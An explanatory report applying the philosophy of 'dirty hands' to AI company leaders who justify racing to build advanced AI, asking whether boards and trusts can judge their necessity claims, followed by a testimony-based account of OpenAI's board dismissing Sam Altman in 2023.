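# Whether Private Governance Bodies Can Hold Racing AI Leaders to Account

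## Dirty hands, racing leaders and the bodies that oversee them

Philosophers say leaders have "dirty hands" when they do a real moral wrong because it seems necessary to prevent something worse. The literature is mostly about politics and war, but the heads of some artificial intelligence companies now defend their work in much the same terms. They say that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but that they must build it because someone worse would otherwise build it first. Two American companies figure most in this debate: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes a rival system called Claude. Both compete to build the most advanced AI and have unusual arrangements for overseeing their leaders.

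### Walzer's dilemma

The modern discussion begins with the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who in *Political Action* (1973) imagined a politician elected on a promise to end a long colonial war. The politician bears no responsibility for the war and has always opposed it. He travels to the colonial capital to negotiate and finds a terrorist campaign under way. His officials have captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within a day. They ask him to authorise torture. He believes that torture is always wrong, and often said so when running for office, but he gives the order for the sake of the people in the buildings.

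Walzer holds that the politician is right to order torture but is still guilty of a wrong. The order is the best thing to do on the whole, and an official who refused to give it would fail the people he has a duty to protect. But the rule against torture still applies even when there is a good reason to override it. Augustine's soldier grieves over killing in a just war but, in Augustine's view, has done nothing wrong. Walzer's politician has committed what Walzer calls a moral crime, so regret is too weak a response.

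Walzer's evidence is how people talk after breaking a moral rule. They tend to offer both a justification, which denies fault, and an excuse, which admits it, as Hamlet does when he says that he must be cruel only to be kind. If moral rules merely summarized past calculations, as some utilitarians hold, a person who broke one for good reasons would have nothing to excuse and might even feel proud.

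Many philosophers reject this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes Kai Nielsen, who considers the whole category a conceptual confusion. He argues that the leader should choose the lesser evil and may well feel guilty afterwards, but is not guilty. Absolutists also reject the paradox, because they think the politician should never have given the order. Walzer's appeal to ordinary speech shows how people regard broken rules, but does not show that they are correct. The leader needs a check whichever side is right, because even Nielsen's leader can be mistaken about which evil is the lesser. Walzer himself observes that politicians commit "crimes that they only think ought to be committed".

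How bad things must be before dirty-hands reasoning applies is also disputed, and Walzer changed his mind about it. In 1973 he was willing to extend it to a candidate who makes a corrupt deal over school contracts to win an important election. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he later limited it to a "supreme emergency", in which the survival of a whole community is at stake. AI leaders appeal to stakes of that size.

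### The necessity claim

A racing leader is the head of an AI company who justifies racing to build advanced AI on the grounds that others would do it worse. This justification is a necessity claim. In its strongest form, the claim is that many groups can build powerful AI, so one company's abstention would not prevent it, and that the danger depends on how the makers train, test and guard what they build. A careful company at the frontier can hold back a dangerous model, publish safety methods that its rivals copy, build defences against other people's AI and use what it knows to press for regulation. A company that has dropped out can do much less of this. On this argument, abstaining would leave the world in more danger, and a leader who abstained would resemble a politician who let the bombs go off to keep a clean conscience.

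In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. He thinks safe AI is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind, and he now wants the whole field to slow down. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote to shape its model's character, more bluntly describes the company's decision to develop a technology it thinks might be among the most dangerous in history as "a calculated bet", based on the assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless.

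The fullest recent statement from OpenAI is *An Alien Mind*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). He writes that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defensive systems against the dangers that other AI poses, but warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly wrote in a company post on 30 November 2026 that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", though within limits on how far it may surpass people (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

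Neither company, then, is arguing for speed regardless of the consequences. The weak point of the claim is that each company is one of the "others" in its rival's argument, so every advance by one gives the next another reason to hurry. Amodei acknowledges part of this when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Pachocki says that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier, but he also says he does not think greatly accelerating such research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively. Racing leaders have helped to create the emergency they appeal to, unlike Walzer's politician, who inherited a war he had opposed.

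It is also unclear how necessary racing is. In a July letter reported by Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter does not establish that a joint slowdown would work, but it does show that many of the people closest to the technology think one is worth preparing for. According to Landymore, Amodei announced at the end of November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it acts as its makers intend). A company that can delay training by six weeks has some room to choose. How much more room it has is a factual question, and a leader who claims that racing is necessary is poorly placed to answer it impartially.

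### What the wrong would be

A necessity claim has the same structure as a dirty-hands claim because both defend doing something normally forbidden to avert something worse. In Walzer's example, the forbidden act is clearly the torture of a prisoner. An AI company that trains a new model, however, may never harm anyone. If it does wrong, it most likely does so by exposing people to a risk of grave harm without their consent.

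The companies' own staff describe the risk as large. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He stressed that current models pose little of this risk and that he was concerned about their successors. No method exists for measuring such a probability, so the figure is best read as an informed insider's belief. That belief matters a good deal to the moral question, because anyone who goes ahead while thinking the odds are anything like that is knowingly gambling with other people's lives. Most of those people are not customers, employees or shareholders of any AI company, and they cannot opt out.

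One reply is that people face many risks they never individually agreed to, such as those drivers impose on pedestrians and airlines impose on people under their flight paths. It is true that not every risk imposed without consent is wrong. But the risk from aviation is small, and a public regulator decides how much of it is acceptable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also compares AI with aircraft, and concludes that the most capable models should undergo compulsory testing, with a government able to block their release. The comparison is much weaker when the company alone decides how much danger is acceptable.

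A leader might also say that any harm would be someone else's doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which warring factions exploit the food and medicine that aid agencies provide. It endorses Jennifer Rubenstein's view that the agencies do not have dirty hands, in part because they do not themselves intentionally do harm. Her reasoning may cover a company whose model a criminal misuses despite serious precautions. It fits less well where the danger is that the company loses control of a system it chose to train.

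Racing leaders mostly deny that there is a wrong to answer for. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI "will not put the world in harm's way" (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). In October he argued that the world should accept some risk of misuse, scams and hacking because the benefits of AI far outweigh it (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). In Walzer's terms, these are justifications, not excuses. They may be sound, but a leader's own assurance that he has done no wrong is weak evidence, particularly when he stands to gain from continuing. City AM reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead.

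Walzer thought that people outside politics also get their hands dirty, but he singled out politicians because they claim to act for everyone while also serving themselves, rule over others, and use violence. Company heads do not command armies, but like his politicians, they claim to act for everyone (OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity) and risk the safety of people who never appointed them.

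### Accountability

Walzer thought that someone other than the leader should judge a leader with dirty hands and set the penalty, though he could name no authority to set it. Scholars of public administration have worked out what this involves. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

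Each part of the definition excludes something often mistaken for accountability. Openness alone does not qualify, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. The essays by Amodei and Pachocki explain and justify a great deal, but they address the general public, and no reader can compel a reply. Consultation does not qualify either, because it takes place before a decision, while accountability concerns past conduct. Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences, giving an account is only a non-committal provision of information.

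He is permissive on other points. The forum need not be the actor's superior, and a court usually is not. Consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and parliament acts on the findings. An actor may also take on the obligation voluntarily. The definition therefore does not disqualify an overseer merely because a company's founders designed it.

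### Boards, charities and trusts

A private governance body is a board, trust or committee that a company's or charity's own documents create to oversee its leaders. Courts, regulators, attorneys general and legislatures are public bodies, whose authority comes from law. The two kinds overlap because the law imposes duties on private governance bodies and decides who may sue over those duties. The rules below are those of the United States, particularly Delaware, where OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are incorporated.

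A corporation's board of directors has legal authority over it and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders normally elect the directors. In an ordinary business, directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is an obligation to use their power for someone else's benefit. They must inform themselves properly before deciding and put the company's interests ahead of their own. The company can sue a director who breaches this duty, but because the board controls the company's lawsuits, the law also lets shareholders sue on the company's behalf. Judges seldom second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and without a personal stake. Members of the public endangered by the company's product have no claim under this duty. Injury law may give them one, but generally only after the harm has happened.

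A nonprofit corporation has no owners, and its directors owe their duties to its stated purpose. If it controls a business, it is that business's nonprofit parent. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of OpenAI's commercial company and can appoint and remove all of that company's directors. Because a charity has no shareholders who could sue, the state attorney general normally enforces its directors' duties on the public's behalf. Some states also let a fellow director sue, but ordinary citizens usually cannot, even if the charity's purpose is to benefit all of them.

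OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's activities affect. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, not the people affected. The shareholders must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares between them or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so shareholders who together hold $2 million of its shares can now sue. Winning would be harder, because directors meet the duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and one that some sensible person would approve.

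In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property or powers for named beneficiaries, who can take them to court. A purpose trust serves a goal instead, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue. If the purpose is charitable, the attorney general normally enforces the trust. Otherwise, the trust's founding document or a court must name someone to enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust that can elect a majority of the company's board. It has up to five trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic.

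The people who bear the risk cannot sue under any of these arrangements to enforce the duties of those who oversee the company. They must rely on an attorney general, directors, trustees or large shareholders to act. Legal power may also prove fragile when used. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. Can a private governance body nonetheless give external judgment on a racing leader's claim of necessity, or can only a public body do that?

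## What an outside judge of a leader's necessity claim needs

Whether a board or a court can judge a racing leader depends on what the judging involves. Walzer approached this by comparing three traditions of thought about rulers who do wrong for good reasons, represented by Niccolò Machiavelli, Max Weber and Albert Camus. He thought each was partly right but did not believe he could combine them into a wholly right view.

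### Glory, anguish and execution

Machiavelli, writing in Florence in the early sixteenth century, taught that a good man who wants to found or reform a republic must learn how not to be good. His examples include Romulus, who murdered his brother, and Numa, who lied to the people. Success excuses such acts, but on Walzer's reading it does not make them right. Other people just decide that the results were worth it, or praise the achievement and forget the crimes. A ruler who does bad things and fails gets no credit for his good intentions. Machiavelli never says how the successful ruler feels about what he did. Walzer guesses that the ruler basks in his glory, and notes that this makes it hard to explain why he was ever reluctant to do wrong.

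Only prudence restrains such a ruler, and he is judged by results. Walzer rejects a similar idea from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that a leader's crime proves justified if the hoped-for good arrives. Walzer objects that outcomes have many causes and may owe a great deal to chance. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to wait and see whether a racing leader was right. A good outcome from advanced AI may owe more to luck than to any company's care, and a verdict reached after a catastrophe will come too late to be of use.

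In his lecture "Politics as a Vocation" (1919), the German sociologist Weber describes a mature politician who knows that he must sometimes use evil means, gives up hope of saving his soul and suffers for it. Walzer values this self-awareness but does not accept the suffering as a penalty, because the leader "himself fixes the price he pays" and nobody else can tell whether he suffers, or how much. Walzer also thinks that the suffering sometimes needs public expression, since punishment confirms a community's sense that certain acts are wrong. It also needs a limit, because people do not want to be ruled by men who believe their souls are already lost.

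Anguish is poor evidence of necessity, too. Drawing on Weber's warnings about vanity, the political theorist Edward Hall (2026) argues in *Seductions of Power* that power can make leaders feel that they hold history in their hands, and so make them too ready to use that power. He quotes the writer Ariel Dorfman's remark that torturers generally think of themselves as dedicated patriots who get their hands dirty, and perhaps lose some sleep, to protect everyone else. Most of them were mistaken unless most torture really was necessary, which Hall does not believe. An AI executive's sleepless nights may likewise be real without showing that he had to take the risk that causes them.

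In Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, revolutionaries in tsarist Russia kill for their cause and are prepared to die for having killed, seeing their execution as completing what they did. Walzer finds this extreme, but draws from it a doctrine he prefers to the other two. He compares it with civil disobedience, in which a protester breaks the law and accepts the penalty. Under this doctrine, a leader with dirty hands has committed a definite crime and should face a definite penalty, after which his hands are as clean as human hands can be. Considering what penalty would fit also forces people to look closely at the wrong.

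The assassins, however, have someone to punish them, and politicians rarely do. When people break the law for moral reasons, the state punishes them. But usually nobody enforces moral rules against a politician who breaks them in his official capacity for reasons of state. Walzer admits that he knows of no authority that could enforce them, apart from the priest in the confessional.

Some philosophers who accept the idea of dirty hands would not want the leader punished, even if they could find someone to do it. *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze 2023) surveys the dispute. Neil Levy argues that a leader who had no real chance to act morally does not deserve blame. Tamar Meisels argues that it is wrong to punish people for doing what we would have wanted them to do. Cristina Roadevin proposes a "no-fault forgiveness", which condemns the act while recognising the good it did. Peter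 Digeser objects that forgiveness would make it too easy for politicians to present immoral acts as necessary, and recommends keeping a suspicious distance instead.

Levy's and Meisels's arguments work only if the necessity was real, so somebody still has to find out whether it was. Racing is also an ongoing activity, unlike a single order to torture a prisoner. A judge might conclude that an AI executive acted in good faith and deserves no punishment, but that he must not train the next model. The consequences that matter for a racing leader may therefore be a delay, a condition or removal from the job.

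### The five requirements

This report uses five requirements to compare outside judges: independence, information, standing, power to impose consequences, and public reasons. They are drawn from Walzer, Bovens and later work on dirty hands, and have no official status. Walzer did not list the qualifications of a judge. Bovens defines accountability partly by a forum that can question an actor, pass judgement and expose the actor to consequences.

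A hypothetical case shows why each of the five qualifications is needed. The chief executive of an AI company wants to release a model that, according to his own testers, might help someone attack an electricity grid. He says that a less careful rival will release something similar within three months, and that by going first his company can help the grid's operators prepare. A panel of five people must decide whether he may proceed. Suppose the panel has only four of the qualifications, with a different one missing each time.

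The case for **independence** follows from Walzer's complaint that Weber's hero sets his own penalty. Hall adds that even well-meaning leaders are likely to judge badly in their own case, because the wish for credit distorts their reasoning. Moving the decision to other people helps only if they do not share the leader's interest in the answer. Imagine that voters elected the panel, but three of its members have secretly accepted well-paid jobs at the company, to start when their terms end. They approve the release and publish a persuasive explanation. The explanation might be correct, but it is worthless as a check, because they would have found a reason to approve almost anything.

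A judge's need for **information** is unusually great in dirty-hands cases. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze, in *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution* (2014), says that citizens judging an elected politician after the event would have to know how serious the threat was, how grave a wrong the politician committed, what he intended, what actually followed, what duties his office carried and how much harm he did to democracy. De Wijze concedes that judges will sometimes acquit the guilty and punish leaders who acted rightly. In the invented case, the panel knows about the rival only what the chief executive tells it. The chief executive sincerely believes that the rival is three months behind, but the rival's engineers have run into a problem that will take them a year to solve. An honest and diligent panel then approves a release that it would have postponed had it been able to check.

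Without **power to impose consequences**, the panel can tell the chief executive that the model's danger outweighs its benefit, but he can still release it. Bovens allows another body to impose the consequences, so an advisory panel might be enough if a regulator reliably acted on its findings. A panel with the power to block a release must also be able to keep the block in place. A written right to do so gives it little effective power if the company's investors and engineers can make it back down the following week.

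**Public reasons** are the judge's explanation of its decision to the people affected. Bovens's definition requires the actor to explain, but Walzer's argument implies that the judge must explain too, because a penalty cannot confirm that an act was wrong if nobody knows what the penalty was for. Suppose the panel blocks the release without saying why. Other companies won't know what to change, because they can't tell whether the danger to the grid was too great or the testing too careless. People who live near the grid won't know whether the panel was protecting them or settling a quarrel with the chief executive.

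An outside judge can withhold the details of an attack and still say how likely it thought the attack was, and why it found the risk acceptable or not. For AI, the danger that details of a model could help an attacker is a better argument for secrecy than the one Richard Bellamy makes about politicians with dirty hands. As Nick and de Wijze report, Bellamy thinks these politicians should wear "clean gloves" and conceal what they did, so that citizens do not lose faith in a democracy that can never quite live up to its ideals. Nick and de Wijze point out that the concealment is a second wrong, because it stops citizens from holding their leaders to account. They say such politicians have "doubly dirty hands", a phrase they borrow from the political theorist Dennis Thompson.

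**Standing**, a judge's entitlement to judge on behalf of the people a decision affects, is harder to define precisely. Suppose the panel now consists of five distinguished engineers whom the company's founders chose and can no longer remove. They have no stake in the company, see all the evidence, can block the release and will publish their reasons. They conclude that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a long blackout is acceptable in exchange for better-defended grids, and allow the release. Their calculation may be sensible, but a patient who depends on a ventilator at home could still ask who entitled five strangers to accept that risk for her. The engineers could not answer her by pointing to their expertise.

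### Why only a public body might qualify

If the patient's objection is sound, it may rule out every private judge. Its strongest support comes from work on democratic dirty hands, the necessary wrongs done by leaders whose power comes from the citizens they govern. De Wijze quotes Thompson's argument that democratic officials face a further dilemma because they are supposed to act with citizens' consent. If they obtain consent, citizens share the guilt. If they act without it, they commit a second wrong, against the democratic process, and cast doubt on whether the original decision was justified. Secrecy and deceit damage the public discussion through which citizens could have decided whether it was.

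de Wijze agrees that politicians hold their power by delegation and must answer to the citizens who delegated it. Citizens can do the judging at an election, and institutions can do it for them, for instance through a parliamentary committee or a criminal trial.

De Wijze writes about elected politicians and never says that only public bodies may judge, but it is easy to extend his argument to the view that only a public body can judge a racing leader. On this view, if the leader does wrong by endangering the public without its consent, then the public is the injured party, and the right to condemn or excuse him belongs to it. Millions of people cannot exercise that right directly, so they need agents they have authorised, and only courts, legislatures and other public bodies have such authority. A company's board could discipline its chief executive for wronging the company, but would have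 no more right than any other group of strangers to settle what he owes everyone else.

Some critics of dirty-hands theory would go further and have public institutions decide in advance. David Shugarman and Sharon Sutherland, whose work de Wijze discusses, argue that a properly functioning democracy has no room for a lone leader who breaks moral rules on his own judgement. If the police need to deceive criminals, for example, legislators can specify beforehand what deception is allowed. De Wijze answers that some emergencies leave no time for consultation and others require secrecy, so leaders can often account for themselves only afterwards. His answer is good when a bomb will go off within a day, but weaker for AI companies, which plan the training and release of models over weeks or months. That gives a legislature time to decide how much danger it will tolerate, and judging afterwards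 may be pointless if the harm could be irreversible.

### The case for private judges

The opposing case starts from the claim that dirty hands are not a specifically political problem. Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, argues that anyone can face the predicament Walzer described, and that Walzer had no good reason to confine it to politicians. Acting on other people's behalf, vanity and violence all occur outside politics. Tillyris (2023), in *Dirty hands as a 'weapon of the weak'*, also objects to treating dirty hands as a privilege of the powerful. Giorgini (2023), in *Machiavellian Variations, or When Moral Convictions and Political Duties Collide*, defends the older view that the problem belongs to politicians because they are responsible for ultimate decisions, and says that people who want clean hands should stay out of politics.

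Zaibert's example comes from the Second World War, when the Nazis put Chaim Rumkowski in charge of the Jewish ghetto in Łódź and Adam Czerniaków in charge of the one in Warsaw. When the Nazis ordered Czerniaków to help deport children to their deaths, he killed himself. Rumkowski co-operated with deportations and claimed that he was saving as many people as he could. Zaibert does not say which man acted better. Both had cabinets and police forces, but they were prisoners with no real political power, and Zaibert doubts that they were politicians at all. Yet they faced about as terrible a choice as anyone can. If Zaibert is right, a chief executive can face the problem without holding public office, and the people who respond to his conduct need not hold public office either.

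Punishment can happen outside the state. Zaibert defines it as making someone suffer in response to a perceived wrong, which people do to friends, relatives and strangers. He imagines discovering that your best friend has done something horrible and wondering whether to punish her. The usual reasons for and against punishment apply, but many of the restrictions on a court do not. For example, she cannot demand a mistrial because you learned of the deed by reading her diary, even though you should not have read it.

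Much the same freedom could make a private governance body useful. A board can act on a well-founded loss of trust long before anyone could prove an offence in court, and it may learn of a problem before outsiders do. Nick and de Wijze also note that scholars already apply the idea of dirty hands to doctors, lawyers, police officers and business leaders. Their business examples include dismissing employees to increase returns and deciding whether to spend more on the environment than the law requires. In each case, someone inside the company may be well placed to see the wrong and object to it.

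The example of the friend covers only part of what a private judge of a racing leader would need, because excusing someone takes more standing than condemning them. You can be appalled by your friend's conduct and end the friendship, but you can't forgive her on behalf of the person she hurt. Walzer draws a similar line in his discussion of Merleau-Ponty, where he says that a leader's victims might absolve him but that history cannot. If a board stops its chief executive from releasing a dangerous model, the people it protects have little reason to complain that they never elected it. If the board allows the release, it has accepted a risk for them, and they can reasonably say that it had no right to. A private governance body therefore has a more legitimate claim to veto a release than to permit one.

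Public bodies also sometimes lack the standing that the argument for them assumes. An American court or agency can claim to act for Americans, but a model that escapes its makers' control could harm people in Brazil or Kenya, who never voted for the American government. On a strict view, nobody has standing to accept that risk for all of them. Treating standing as a matter of degree is more realistic. An elected government has much of it, though less than the argument implies, and a panel appointed by a company's founders has very little. The founders could increase the panel's standing somewhat by letting outside organisations choose some of its members.

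### Leaders without a mandate

An elected politician who does something terrible can at least say that voters gave him the job of protecting them. The people an AI company's chief executive endangers never gave him that job and cannot vote him out.

The executive's lack of a public mandate weakens his defence, even though it means he has no mandate to betray. If he declined to build the next model, he would break no promise to protect the public, so he cannot claim that his office left him no choice. Walzer thought that people outside politics probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might be forced to do terrible things. Zaibert disagrees, and argues that anyone who can prevent a great harm only by doing a lesser one may have something close to a duty to do the lesser harm. Even such a duty would not exempt an executive from judgment. Similarly, a passer-by who breaks down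 a stranger's door to rescue a child from a fire does the right thing, but still owes the owner an explanation and perhaps compensation for the door.

An executive could reply that he does have duties of office, to shareholders or to his company's mission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that a role's duties depend on more general moral duties, which can override them. It cites the case of a counsellor at the University of California whose client planned to kill his former girlfriend, Tarasoff. The counsellor broke confidentiality to tell the police, who investigated but took no further action, and the client murdered her. A court later held that the counsellor should also have warned Tarasoff or her family. His professional duty to his client did not cancel his duty to a stranger in danger, and an executive's duty to keep his company competitive is no better a reason to disregard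 strangers.

The lack of a mandate also changes the public's position. According to de Wijze, the philosopher David Archard argues that citizens share some of the guilt when politicians dirty their hands, because they authorised the politicians to act for them. People endangered by an AI company share no such guilt because they authorised nothing, but they also have no election in which to judge its leaders. An outside judge has to make up for that. If the same founders choose both the chief executive and the people who judge him, the public has authorised neither.

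### When the judge shares the leader's premise

A judge could meet all five requirements and still be useless if it accepted the necessity claim in full. Suppose a panel believes that someone worse will build advanced AI first unless this company does. The panel will then see every slowdown as dangerous, so it can excuse the use of a poorly tested model in March, a weaker security rule in June and a larger training run in September, all for the same reason. Even if no members are corrupt or afraid of the chief executive, he can persuade them every time because they accepted his main premise before he began.

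Hall explains why such a judge is dangerous. Leaders often claim necessity falsely, and an adviser who recommends a terrible act will always say it is necessary. He therefore worries that dirty-hands theory may do harm by making politicians and citizens more willing to believe such claims. He allows that true cases are possible, but thinks responsible people should be very hard to convince that they face one. Hall is concerned with political violence, but the same reasoning applies to a company that presents each new risk as necessary to stay ahead.

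Company boards are prone to this problem because they tend to recruit people who believe in the company's purpose. Governments are prone to it too, because a government that wants its own country to win an AI race may regard a racing leader as an ally and treat his necessity claim as national policy. It would have much better standing and far more power than a board, and might use both to protect him. Replacing a private judge with a public one does not solve the problem if both want the same company to win.

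Even Walzer seems to have believed governments more readily than others who pleaded necessity. When terrorists claimed that violence was their last resort, he called this a pretence and pointed out how few alternatives they had tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that he showed no such scepticism when governments said they had no alternative to bombing civilians.

A judge can avoid this trap without rejecting the necessity claim. A judge who believed that all work on advanced AI was wrong would condemn careful and reckless developers alike, and would be no more useful than one who excused everything. A better approach is to divide the claim into parts that evidence could contradict. Hall reports how the philosopher Henry Shue did this with the case for torturing a prisoner who supposedly knows where a bomb is. That case assumes that the authorities have caught the right person and that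 he will quickly tell them the truth, and in practice they can seldom be sure of either. A racing leader likewise assumes that his rival is close behind, that the rival is more dangerous, and that taking this particular risk will affect which of them leads. These assumptions could be wrong for the model under review even if the leader is right about the race in general.

A judge who refuses the leader may also bear some moral responsibility for what follows. Walzer ends his essay by warning that people cannot punish a leader for his crimes without dirtying their own hands. If the judge delays a careful company, a careless one might overtake it, and the fear of being partly responsible for the result is a further temptation to say yes.

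The judge also needs to recheck a necessity claim over time, because the emergency behind it can end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Walzer believed that the danger of a Nazi victory justified Britain's bombing of German cities only until roughly the end of 1941. The bombing continued after the emergency had passed, and he considered the later raids immoral. A judge who accepted the necessity argument in 1940 and never reconsidered it would have approved those raids too.

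## What OpenAI's board knew when it dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, so most accounts treat the episode as a test of the board's power. It also tested how much the board knew, because even powerful directors cannot properly judge a leader's conduct if they know too little about it.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI and left its board in 2018, claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned former directors and executives under oath in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard from them in person or on video in spring 2026. The case did not depend on whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, and Musk has a competing AI company. Still, sworn testimony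 is better evidence than anonymous accounts in the press. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) excluded a Wall Street Journal article about the dismissal as hearsay but allowed testimony about an article written by two former directors.

### Six directors and their power

The board ran OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the commercial company. Three of its six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, board chair Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

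The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at any intellectual task) benefit all of humanity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of such a duty. He said that directors may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

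The board had clear formal power over Altman. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the governing body for all its activities. Four of the six directors were enough to remove Altman from his job and the board, and to remove Brockman as chairman. But whether the board could use that power depended on who held the seats. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his questioning on 1 October 2025, Sutskever says he had been considering replacing Altman for at least a year. He thought it became feasible only after several directors left in quick succession and most of those who remained were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

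None of the three outside directors owned shares in OpenAI, but they had other ties. D'Angelo's company sold Poe, a product that ran on models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever about Toner's links to Anthropic. Toner had been associated with the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, as had Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, helps to run Anthropic. Sutskever knew of this only vaguely, and the connection is distant. His own interest was much larger. His vested shares were worth about $4 billion, according to a text exchange from the days after the dismissal that Heath (2026) reports in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. He stood to lose a great deal if the dismissal damaged the company, so greed is unlikely to explain his vote.

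### The complaints

McCauley testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and senior managers' worries. In her deposition, which Heath quotes, she agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision to dismiss him. Three concerned the joint safety board, a committee of OpenAI and Microsoft staff that reviewed models before release.

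In the first incident, Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. In the second, he failed to tell them that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the committee's review. McCauley confirmed that both incidents mattered. The Wall Street Journal article that the judge excluded adds that Toner asked for proof of the three approvals and found only one, and that an outside director heard about the India test from an employee who stopped the director in a hallway after a board meeting. Those details come from the newspaper's reporting, not from testimony.

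The third incident is better documented. Altman allegedly said that OpenAI's legal department had decided that a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the committee's review. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that this was false. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that the executive Jason Kwon gave her a different account of the legal position, and that she put the model through review anyway. Musk's lawyer nevertheless asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without any review. The evidence that Altman made a false statement is much stronger than the evidence that the model skipped review.

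The directors also complained that they had no warning of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her saying that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board knowing little. McCauley confirmed that the directors had no warning, as did Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, who said that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern". Zilis had a personal relationship with Musk, which the judge considered highly relevant to her credibility, but on this point she agreed with Toner and McCauley, who had no such tie. This complaint is therefore one of the best supported, though it shows that Altman left the directors uninformed, not that he lied to them.

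Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies, was a complaint separate from McCauley's six. Toner testified that investors and founders asked D'Angelo at a dinner how the fund worked and whether it created conflicts of interest. He emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. Toner objected that Altman had not disclosed this while sitting on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman answered at the trial that he had never received money from the fund. Lopatto (2026) reports him saying that he had held the position temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI shares. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of profiteering, but it does not explain why the directors learned of his ownership only after D'Angelo asked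 about the fund.

Other complaints concerned what Altman told directors about one another. McCauley agreed that he had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that he said this to another director. Toner had recently published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, and he testified that he himself had at one point supported removing her.

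Toner described a similar dispute over D'Angelo. The board had agreed that directors could not be closely involved with a company training advanced models to compete with OpenAI's. D'Angelo's company only used other companies' models, but in April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large. Brockman then raised a different objection, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was confusing the staff. Toner persuaded Altman to discuss the problem with D'Angelo first. She said she later learned that Altman had complained to D'Angelo only about the use of Anthropic's models in Poe. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to take oversight seriously.

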